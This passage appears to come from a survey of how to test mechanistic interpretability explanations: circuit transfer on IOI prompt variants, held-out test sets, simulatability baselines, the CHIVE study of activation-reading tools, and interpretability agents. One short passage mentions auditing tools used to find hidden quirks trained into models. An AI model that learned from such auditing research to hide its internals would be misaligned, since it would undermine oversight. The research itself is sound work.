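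Rai and colleagues ran that kind of test on variants they built of four tasks, using 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 held-out prompts to test it. They ran each circuit on the held-out prompts of related variants. Their faithfulness score is 1 when the circuit matches the full model and 0 when it does no better than a model with everything ablated. A circuit fails to transfer if it scores lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

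Across three models they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs both circuits transferred, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. Of the 21 IOI pairs, only 3 transferred both ways and 4 failed both ways. These are some of the scores for GPT-2 small, using circuits with 5% of its edges:

| Prompts tested | Circuit found on the same variant | Circuit found on the other variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
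| Indirect object first | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Subject first | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| First names | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Letters ("Person X") | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Changing names to letters caused failures in both directions in all three models. The result also held in GPT-2 small when Rai and colleagues found the circuits by ablating each edge directly, so it probably isn't an artifact of the faster method.

The other failures are harder to interpret, partly because a "failure" can be a small loss. In one of the seven pairs, a borrowed circuit scored 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the variant's own circuit. The allowance for noise also covers only the choice of test prompts, although repeating the circuit search would change the circuit too. Circuits from two halves of the same variant overlapped by 0.58, barely more than the median of 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way.

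In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on subject-first prompts did better than the variant's own circuit on four of the six other IOI variants, and came within 0.06 of it on the other two. A failed transfer may therefore mean that the search found a poor circuit for one variant, even if the model handles both variants in much the same way.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether structural differences between circuits matter. They used a copying task in which the model is given a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C" and should continue with "D". They kept the task fixed but chose words that were more or less common in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, each repeated three times in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

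In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from the search rather than from specialisation. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and repeating the search within a band gave an overlap of only 0.39.

The circuits also worked on each other's inputs. On average, a circuit's accuracy was only 2 or 3 percentage points lower on other bands than on its own. Edges that appeared in just one band's circuit helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped that one. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

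The one sizeable exception was in the largest model, where circuits from rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

A test that never finds different mechanisms would also produce these results, so they built a case where the mechanisms did differ. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. They ablated parts of six models to confirm that the two behaviours relied on separate components. In this case, the same procedure found little overlap between the circuits for the two cues (0.21, against 0.79 for repeated searches on one cue), and edges specific to one cue did not help with the other.

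### How both findings can hold

Makou and colleagues changed the words of the prompt but kept its form, which puts their test near the top of the table of held-out inputs. Wu, Franco, Rai and their colleagues changed the order, wording or structure.

Subject-verb agreement shows the contrast well, because two of the studies used it. Wu and colleagues compared templates as different as "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", and found almost disjoint circuits. Makou and colleagues repeated their experiment on agreement with six-token prompts, changing only how common the nouns were, and the circuits again transferred broadly. A model could easily use one procedure for all the nouns in a sentence pattern and another procedure for a different pattern. (The models differed too, so the comparison isn't a clean one.)

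The studies also measured different things. Low overlap shows that two searches picked different edges, but not that the model computes the answer differently, because a model with several redundant routes can yield a different circuit each time. Most of Wu and colleagues' evidence is about overlap, as is the clustering in Franco and colleagues' study. The evidence from transfer is more informative but mixed. It supports different mechanisms most clearly for names and letters, and much more weakly for many other pairs.

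For an explanation meant to cover a whole task, the consequences depend on what it claims:

- **Which edges make up the circuit.** Makou and colleagues' results count against any claim that one set of edges is *the* circuit, since other sets do equally well.
- **What the heads do.** This can survive a change of prompt. Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to in both name orders.
- **How the heads get their information.** This may need a separate account for each order. An explanation of how head 9.9 finds "Kelly" that relies on her coming second can't explain how it finds "Mary" when she comes first.

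Pooling different kinds of prompts can hide differences in how the model handles them. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in GPT-2 small using an equal mixture of IOI prompts and prompts from a sequence-copying task. The resulting circuit scored 0.63 on each task. The circuit found using only copying prompts scored −0.47 on IOI, and the circuit found using only IOI prompts scored 0.24 on copying. Someone who saw only the 0.63 scores might conclude that the model does both tasks in the same way. The original IOI prompts mixed two name orders, so a good average on them doesn't show that one explanation fits both orders. Testers should report results for each kind of prompt separately.

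The studies also suggest that the model may process prompts differently even when they look similar to people. Replacing "Mary" with "Person X", a seemingly trivial change, caused the most consistent failures. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in four languages in a multilingual model and found that the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so swapping two names changed the circuit more than translating the sentence into French did.

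### Keeping discovery, revision and test data apart

Researchers need three sets of prompts. They use the discovery set to find the circuit and write the explanation, and the revision set to find and fix mistakes in the explanation. They open the test set once, after they finish revising.

Makou and colleagues did something similar for circuits. They divided each set of 1,500 sequences into 1,050 for finding the circuit, 225 for choosing how much to prune it and 225 for the final test. They also chose the pruning threshold using the mixed control condition, so that the threshold wouldn't favour one frequency band.

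A random split isn't enough for prompts built from templates. If 1,500 prompts from 15 templates are split at random, every template will almost certainly appear in all three sets, and the test prompts will be new only in their combinations of names, places and objects. To test new wording, the tester has to assign each whole template to one set, and to test new names, do the same with each name.

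Leakage is harder to avoid during revision. Suppose a researcher adds an exception to the three-step rule for prompts with an extra "Mary", then another for "Mary Park", and retests the rule on the same prompts after each change. The score improves, but those prompts now belong to the revision set and can no longer serve as a held-out test.

The effect can be large even when no revision helps. Suppose an author tries 20 versions of a rule on 100 prompts with two possible answers, and every version is no better than a coin toss. The number of correct answers for each version has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. If the versions are independent, the best of them should get about 59, which looks like a real improvement. On 100 new prompts, that same version should get about 50. Real revisions are not independent because they resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller but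 doesn't remove it.

The simplest protection is to have someone else hold the test set and return results only for the final version of the explanation. If that version fails, the author can study the failures, but a revised explanation needs a new test set.

Selecting prompts by the model's answers causes another kind of leakage. Franco and colleagues traced circuits only on prompts that the model answered correctly, which makes sense for studying how it gets the right answer. A test set filtered this way would contain none of the model's mistakes, so an explanation that always predicts the right answer would get a perfect score. Testers should filter on properties of the prompt, such as whether a name is a single token.

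### A worked test set for the IOI explanation

Take the IOI explanation with the scope from the prediction sheet, so that the rule covers prompts in which exactly one name repeats. A reasonable test set might look like this:

| Kind of input | Prompts | Construction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New names, original templates | 120 | 15 templates × 4 pairs of names × 2 name orders |
| New wording, both name orders | 400 | 40 new templates × 5 pairs of names × 2 name orders |
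| Extra sentence without names | 200 | 40 new templates × 5 pairs of names, one order each |
| Third name that occurs once | 200 | 40 new templates × 5 sets of names |
| Search for failures | 150 | The 50 worst prompts from a pool of 5,000, plus 100 new prompts |
| Corpus text | 200 | Passages that fit the scope |

The group of inputs with new names is small because almost any explanation of the task would pass this test. It mainly catches mistakes in the setup and unexpected dependence on particular names. The names should come from outside the original list of 100. Each should also be a single token in GPT-2's tokenizer, because otherwise the logit difference compares only fragments of names.

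**New wording** is the largest group because the results of the studies above differ most on wording and order. Each sentence appears in both orders with the same names, so the tester can score each order separately and compare them directly.

The number of templates matters more than the number of prompts. Prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together, and a standard formula for the effective sample size is

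n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number from each template and ρ is the correlation between prompts that share a template. If ρ is 0.1, then 200 prompts from 8 templates are worth about 59 independent ones, while 200 prompts from 40 templates are worth about 143. For a success rate near 50%, this narrows the margin of error from about 13 percentage points to 8.

For the **extra-sentence** group, the tester adds a sentence such as "It was raining" before the final clause. This doesn't cause another name to repeat, so the rule predicts the same answer, and the tester can compare each prompt with the matching one from the new-wording group. In the "Mary Park" experiment, the change in logit difference had a standard deviation of 0.84. With a similar spread and 200 independent pairs, the margin of error on the average change would be about 0.12, or somewhat more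 after accounting for shared templates. If the average logit difference falls by 0.5, the tester can be confident that something outside the rule affects the answer.

A test prompt can include a third name, as in "When Mary, John and Sam went to the store, John gave a drink to". The rule discards "John" and leaves two names. It predicts that both will rank above "John", but not which of them will rank higher. Rai and colleagues also used three-person prompts, but two names repeat in theirs.

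**Search for failures.** The tester generates 5,000 prompts within the scope, using templates that no other group uses, and picks the 50 on which the model most strongly prefers the repeated name. Reading them may suggest a cause, such as a particular verb. The tester then writes 100 new prompts with that feature to see whether the failure recurs. Any overall success rate should exclude the 50 worst prompts, because the tester chose them for failing.

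Testing the explanation on 200 passages of corpus text gives a rough estimate of how well it does in ordinary use. If the passages are sampled independently at random and the explanation fails on none of them, its true failure rate is probably below 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The new templates should come from someone who hasn't seen the model's answers. That person could write 80 for the new-wording group, with 40 randomly assigned to the sealed test set and the other 40 to the revision set. The author of the explanation can then study every failure on the revision templates and still have an unseen test set.

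## Who makes the predictions: people, language models and no-explanation baselines

Once the test prompts are fixed, a person or language model reads the explanation and predicts what GPT-2 small will do on each one. The predictor also has other knowledge to draw on, so correct predictions support an explanation only if the same predictor does worse without that explanation.

### Simulatability and its two forms

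The simulatability of an explanation is how well someone who has it can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The person, language model or program making the predictions is the simulator. There are two forms of the test:

- In *forward simulation*, the simulator reads the explanation and a new input, and predicts the model's output.
- In *counterfactual simulation*, the simulator also sees an earlier input with the model's output, and predicts what the model will do when that input changes in a particular way. It might see that GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" by 3.5 logits on a standard prompt, for example, and have to predict the effect of inserting "Mary was happy".

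In both forms the right prediction is whatever the model does, even when the model is wrong.

The two terms go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In their counterfactual task, people had to say what change to the input would produce a chosen output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed people a changed input and asked them to predict the model's output. They also pointed out that three earlier studies had used the same examples to explain the model and to test people's predictions, so those tests were not held out.

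In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this kind of test for single neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. Later that year, Huang and colleagues objected that even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons had little of the causal effect the descriptions implied.

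### The gain from an explanation

The basic measure is the difference between two accuracies:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a simulator predicts GPT-2 small's answers on 200 prompts. It gets 150 right (0.75) without the explanation and 158 (0.79) with it, a gain of 0.04. The explanation could have produced this gain by correcting 14 predictions and spoiling 6. In that case, the 95% margin of error on the gain is also about 0.04, so the true gain could be about zero. The tester should keep the individual predictions, because the two accuracies alone don't show how many changed.

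The possible gain also depends on the baseline's score. On standard IOI prompts, a baseline that always predicts IO scores 0.993, so no explanation can add more than 0.007. On Wang and colleagues' prompts with an extra sentence about IO, where the model more often ranks S above IO, the same baseline scores 0.766, so an explanation can add up to 0.234. To improve on the baseline, an explanation has to identify the prompts on which the model ranks S above IO. The three-step rule can't do this because it treats all the prompts alike.

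A simulator also needs a way to record that the explanation implies no prediction. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, told people to predict an output only if the explanation, together with the original question and answer, entailed one. They scored only these predictions and measured precision, the share that were right. This suits a prediction sheet with "no prediction" entries, but an explanation can score well while implying few predictions. If it yields predictions for 20 of 200 prompts and 19 are correct, its precision is 95% but its coverage is only 10%. Those 20 prompts may also be easy, so the tester should report the coverage and the baseline's accuracy on the same 20 prompts.

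### People as simulators

Testing whether an explanation helps people requires human predictors. But people are slow, and explanations can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to modified yes/no questions. The participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer to it and the modified version, with or without GPT-4's explanation of its answer. Their accuracy was 0.614 without the explanation and 0.634 with it, a difference of about 15 correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

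Some explanations made predictions worse. Hong and Roth describe people who changed a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer to the new question. GPT-4 was explaining its own reasoning, so the figures don't transfer directly to circuit explanations, but a tidy diagram of 26 heads could easily have a similar effect. Asking participants for probabilities helps, because a log score penalises a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one.

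If the same people make predictions both with and without the explanation, they have to make the ones without it first, because reading it would affect their later predictions. Some of their improvement may then come from practice. Using two separate groups avoids this but requires more participants. For the IOI explanation, neither group should include people who already know the circuit, which rules out many interpretability researchers.

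### Language models as simulators

A language model can predict thousands of answers for little money, and the tester can start it afresh for every prompt so that nothing it was shown earlier affects its prediction. Its main disadvantage is the amount of information it has already learned in training.

Hong and Roth repeated their experiment with two language models as simulators. Both gained far more from the explanations than the human participants did, about 0.31 for the weaker model and 0.15 for the stronger one. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted better without them. Some of the difference between models and people may come from the scoring, since the models could decline to guess, and an explanation that makes a simulator guess more often can raise its overall accuracy. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs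 only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A gain measured with a language model is therefore poor evidence of how much people would gain.

Fluent explanations may not improve predictions even when the reader is a language model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth tested explanations of which parts of a passage had influenced a model's answer. Fixed templates that quoted the most influential sentence helped a simulator substantially more than versions a language model had rewritten to read smoothly.

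The training data of current language models includes descriptions of the IOI circuit, so a simulator may have learned the explanation even if the tester doesn't supply it. The measured gain from supplying the explanation could then be close to zero even if the explanation is informative. A tester can check for this by asking the simulator to describe the circuit before the test begins.

### Programs as simulators

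The third option is to turn the explanation into code. For the three-step rule, the program counts each name in the prompt, drops any that appear more than once, and returns whatever is left. On a DoubleIO prompt nothing is left, so it returns "no prediction". The program can't fill the gap with common sense, and it gives the same output every time.

The programmer's judgement can still affect the predictions. A programmer might write "return the name with the lowest count", which looks like a neater version of the same rule. It agrees with the earlier program on every prompt from the original templates, but on TripleIO it returns "John", which the explanation doesn't imply. The programmer also has to decide what counts as a name, and so whether the "Mary" in "Mary Park" adds to the count.

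As a precaution, two people can write the program separately, without seeing the model's answers, and run both versions on the test prompts before anyone runs GPT-2 small. Where the versions disagree, the explanation is ambiguous, and the sheet should say "no prediction".

Role descriptions are harder to turn into code. The claim that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from S doesn't include a strength, so a programmer who wants to predict a numerical logit difference has to get the strength from elsewhere. It is reasonable to use a program for the input-output rule and a person or language model for claims that could be coded only with invented numbers.

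### When the simulator solves the task itself

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much language models use the explanations they receive. A language model had to predict how a text classifier would label new texts, for example whether it would label a film review positive or negative, or which occupation it would infer from a biography.

They varied what the simulator saw first. One baseline contained only a description of the task and the names of the classes. A second added 20 example texts with the classifier's labels. Other versions then added one of three kinds of explanation:

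- *attributions*, which score how much each word contributed to a label;
- *rationales*, which are written justifications of a label;
- *concepts*, which are groups of words that summarise patterns in the classifier's internal activations.

The new texts never came with explanations of their own, so the simulator had to apply what it had learned from the examples.

The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A simulator that always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5. On several of the six datasets, simulators given only the task description and class names scored above 0.7. The texts the classifier got right contribute at most 0.5 to that score, so these simulators must also have matched more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes. This is presumably because different models often make the same mistakes.

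Explanations added little to this. Three of the four simulators averaged around 0.64 to 0.68 whatever the prompt contained, and concepts, the most helpful kind of explanation, generally added one to three percentage points. Rationales did not reliably improve any simulator's scores. The fourth and weakest simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with explanations than without.

Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. The clearest evidence comes from the film reviews. With only the task description, every simulator matched the true labels more than 90% of the time, but simulators matched the classifier's labels only 45% to 53% of the time.

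The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference either. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one concept method described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the label. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Simulators generally made worse predictions when told explicitly to reproduce the classifier's answers, even those they disagreed with.

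The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little that was useful. Gains were clearest for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator is less able to work out the answer on its own.

### A baseline that leaks the labels

One remedy is to hide what the classes mean. If the simulator has to choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1", it can't answer from general knowledge, so without examples or explanations it should do no better than chance.

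Poché and colleagues show that hiding the class names creates a different shortcut. They built a dummy explanation whose only "concept" for each class is the name of the class. When the names are visible, the dummy adds no information, and it scored within 0.002 of having no explanation. When the names are hidden, the simulator can learn from the dummy that Class_0 is "surgeon" and go back to classifying the biographies itself. The dummy then scored 0.022 higher than the best real explanation method and 0.138 higher than no explanation, although it contains no information about how the classifier works.

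An explanation can be useful to a simulator without being true of the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility and faithfulness as separate qualities, and simulatability directly measures only utility.

Poché and colleagues recommend including a label-leaking baseline whenever the classes are anonymous. They also recommend using several simulators, preferably the more capable ones, and reporting each one's results separately. They advise repeating the experiment often enough to get stable estimates, and reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance. Where possible, they suggest choosing new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from prior knowledge. They also recommend including extra cases in which the model is wrong.

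### Baselines for a circuit explanation

Poché and colleagues tested attributions, rationales and concepts, but not circuit explanations. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so more capable simulators might use explanations better.

The first shortcut should still apply, because it depends on the simulator's knowledge of the task, not on the kind of explanation. The problem is probably worse for IOI, which is an easy task for a current language model. The shortcut matters less for predictions about components, because knowing English doesn't help predict where head 8.6 will attend, although having read the original paper might.

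Circuit explanations also have a rough equivalent of the label leak. Someone told only that "the model outputs the name that occurs only once" can predict nearly every standard IOI answer without knowing about any heads. If the full circuit explanation does no better than that sentence, correct predictions of the output don't support the roles it assigns to the heads.

A tester could run the same simulator in several conditions:

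| What the simulator receives with each prompt | What a gain over this condition would show |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else | The explanation adds something to general knowledge |
| 20 other prompts with GPT-2 small's answers | It adds something to examples of the behaviour |
| The one-sentence rule about the output | The account of the heads adds something to a summary of the behaviour |
| The explanation with the heads' roles swapped | The particular roles matter, and the gain isn't just an effect of reading a technical text |

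The 20 example prompts should come from the revision set, so that they don't use up test prompts. The last condition deals with the problem in the dentist example, where a relevant concept and an irrelevant one led to the same score. If a simulator does equally well when "name mover" and "duplicate token" are swapped in the explanation, it isn't using those labels.

### CHIVE: do tools that read activations help?

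Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a much larger test against a no-explanation baseline. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, wanted test cases from ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance what causes a behaviour. They built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

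1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second language model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent looks for the cause by editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. It runs up to 15 such experiments.
4. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

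In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function adds "min" to a random number below "max", so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it.

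Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the answer key, rather than the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To exclude borderline cases, they count a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from hypotheses the agent chose to test. A language model that hadn't seen the outcome described each edit, so the wording couldn't reveal the answer.

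The simulator was Claude Opus 4.8. In the baseline condition it read only the conversation and the claim. In the others it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read Gemma's internal activations:

- an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a *natural-language autoencoder*, which turns an activation into a written description;
- a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation into features with short labels.

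None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the simulator rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, under various limits on tool use, the tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the simulator. The tools also didn't help after Claude Fable 5 worked overnight on better prompts and settings for them.

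The simulator used what the tools returned. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed towards the parameter names. In other cases the tools left out the relevant fact or misled the simulator, and the good and bad effects cancelled out. The tools' outputs nearly always described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but those were usually visible in the conversation. The simulator needed the causal link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

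### How far the null result reaches

The same tools had helped in earlier studies, where an auditor had to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. Such a quirk often shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, which the auditor can look for. In CHIVE's cases the cause is already in the prompt, so nothing in the activations stands out.

In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the result. The test is a proxy, since anyone able to run the model could try the edit and see what happens, whereas Anthropic mostly uses these tools where no such check exists. CHIVE's behaviours are also fairly simple, like coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, and more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. Many practical uses concern what a model believed at the time, not what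 it would have done otherwise, and the researchers conclude that their results neither validate nor rule out those uses. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive only, and stating which findings a reader could have reached from the conversation alone.

The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. The simulator could only read activations. If it had been allowed to change them or the prompt, it could have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

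CHIVE's explanations are claims about behaviour, and the study included no circuit explanations. Karvonen and colleagues say that activations alone may not be enough for causal claims, and that finding the link between a feature and a behaviour may require access to the model's weights or circuits. A circuit explanation would fit their design well. Researchers would write it beforehand, using interventions on other prompts, so giving it to the simulator wouldn't break the ban on interventions.

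The study also adds to the evidence that results depend on the simulator. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models. The explanations helped weak simulators, so a tester who used only a weak simulator would have approved them. But they misled strong simulators, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

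### Why matching a published explanation isn't enough

Language models now both read and write circuit explanations. The easiest way to grade the explanations they write is to compare them with those published by human researchers, which requires no new prompts or predictions. Haklay and colleagues examined this method in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of known circuits and had it use attention patterns and interventions to work out what each one did. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones. Across six tasks, the agent looked competitive with the human experts.

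For IOI, though, Claude had already memorised much of the circuit. When asked about it without experiments or web access, Claude correctly listed the three name movers and the four S-inhibition heads by layer and number, but made some mistakes, such as adding two heads to the duplicate token class. The memorisation would have been easy to miss, because during the experiments Claude never mentioned recognising the task, used little of the original terminology and gave imperfect answers.

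To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues replaced each experimental result with a mixture of the true result and a randomly shuffled copy. If the agent were only reciting from memory, this should have made little difference. Its accuracy hardly changed when the shuffled copy made up 70% or less of the mixture, but fell substantially above that. So the agent does use the evidence, at least when the evidence is bad enough to contradict what it remembers.

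The results at lower noise levels are ambiguous. The agent may have used memory to make up for the corrupted data, or it may have worked out the real attention pattern from the noisy data. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary". At 70% noise, "Mary" keeps 0.27 and some other token may get 0.63, which is misleading on one prompt. Over ten prompts, the other token keeps changing while "Mary" gets 0.27 each time, so an agent that compares the prompts could still find the pattern.

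A language model may guess a published explanation even if it hasn't memorised it. On a task about tracking which object is in which box, Claude said that it didn't recognise the circuit, but still proposed an overall procedure much like the published one. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem with four behaviours whose causes other researchers had identified using a natural-language autoencoder. Two older Claude models, given only a description of the behaviour, named the published cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. When there are so few plausible answers, a match with the published one is weak evidence that anyone has learned something from the model's internals.

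Published descriptions can also be incomplete or wrong, as Haklay and colleagues found when they checked one head's label on ordinary text. They propose scoring a grouping of heads without the published labels, by measuring whether swapping heads within a group changes the model's output less than swapping heads from different groups.

Matching an explanation to the original label also discards information. In one run the agent concluded that head 9.9 finds the human recipient of an action, favours the first person mentioned who isn't acting, and doesn't respond to companies. A grader can only decide whether this is close enough to "name mover", but the agent's explanation makes predictions that the label doesn't. On the test prompt with Mary, John and Sam, it implies that head 9.9 will favour "Mary" over "Sam", whereas the three-step rule leaves both names. Running the prompt would test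 the explanation better than asking a grader.

### What AgenticInterpBench and HyVE score

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the memorisation problem by using circuits that nobody has written about. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. Each transformer implements a short program, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", so the researchers can read each component's role from the program. They left out two IOI models because an agent might remember the circuit.

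Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), examines a component, proposes a role and tests it with an intervention. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. They ran it with four language models:

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role chosen correctly from five categories | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
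| Quality of the written role description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Overall task described correctly | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The first three rows measure agreement with the researchers' annotations, and the fourth measures whether the agent can write working code. None measures prediction on new inputs. HyVE makes predictions when it tests a hypothesis, but it also revises the hypothesis after a failure, so those tests are part of discovery and revision.

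The scores need baselines as well. The most common role accounts for 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would score 0.44 in the first row. For the third row, the agent may be able to work out the task from the examples it sees of the transformer's inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did (0.767), but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the transformer.

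High scores on the benchmark didn't carry over reliably to a naturally trained model either. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged 8 of the 10 role descriptions correct with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 with GPT-5.4, and only 1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best description and task scores on the benchmark. Gemini often treated a component as a cause when its output was only correlated with the answer.

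The benchmark could support a prediction test without much extra work, because its transformers run on any valid sequence. A second language model would read only HyVE's explanation and predict the outputs for new sequences. The same model would repeat the task with only the five input-output examples that come with each transformer, and the difference in accuracy would be the gain from the explanation.

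## Scoring predicted outputs, including the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small nearly always answers standard IOI prompts correctly, so someone who knows only the task can predict most of its outputs and get a high average score. The model's mistakes are more informative, because that person will predict them wrongly.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, score the two kinds of prompt separately. They fix a set of candidate answers for each prompt, which for IOI are the two names. The model's choice is the candidate with the highest logit, and the prompt is an error if that choice is not the right answer. They then run the isolated circuit on the same prompt, check whether it makes the same choice, and report three numbers:

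- *Correct agreement* is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives.
- *Error agreement* is the share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.
- The *gap* is correct agreement minus error agreement.

A circuit that gives the right answer where the model is wrong loses credit, and so does one that gives a different wrong answer.

A tester can score a written explanation the same way, using its predictions in place of the circuit's choices. On standard IOI prompts, the three-step rule always predicts IO, so its correct agreement is 100% and its error agreement is zero.

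### How the base rate hides the errors

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred S to IO on 884 of the 100,000 IOI prompts in a test pool. The table compares three predictors on that pool. The manual circuit consists of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, and EAP-IG is one of the automated methods that score connections. Both circuits use mean ablation.

| Predictor | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Overall agreement | κ |
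| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer IO | 100% | 0% | 99.1% | 0 |
| Manual circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% | 0.17 |
| EAP-IG circuit | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% | 0.34 |

The last two columns are not Zhang and colleagues' figures but simple arithmetic from their rates. For the manual circuit, overall agreement is

0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2% ≈ 98.8%.

Overall agreement ranks the three predictors in exactly the wrong order. The model's errors make up only 0.9% of the pool, so reproducing all of them would add less than a percentage point, and a circuit can lose that much through occasional mismatches on the other prompts. The usual average over logit differences doesn't reveal the problem either, since the manual circuit recovers about 96% of the model's performance on that measure.

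The κ column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent predictors with the same accuracies would agree. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used κ to measure whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures, and called the result error consistency. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ is zero whenever exactly one of the two predictors is always right, so "always answer IO", which is always right, scores zero against a model that makes mistakes.

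But κ is unstable when mistakes are rare. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy near 75%, and no higher than 90%. GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI is far above that limit. Error consistency also doesn't account for which wrong answer each predictor gives, which matters when there are more than two candidates. It usefully supplements the two agreement rates but can't replace them.

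### Results on three groups of tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the manual IOI circuit and circuits from three automated methods. Under mean ablation, the four circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes, so a search that favored right answers can't explain the gap.

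The agreement rates depend on the ablation method, since each method removes different information. Replacing the outputs of heads outside the manual circuit with their values on a single three-name prompt raised the circuit's error agreement to 40.6% but lowered its correct agreement to 91.2%.

In the second task, docstring completion, a four-layer transformer has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. There are 14 candidate answers, and the model gets 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts wrong.

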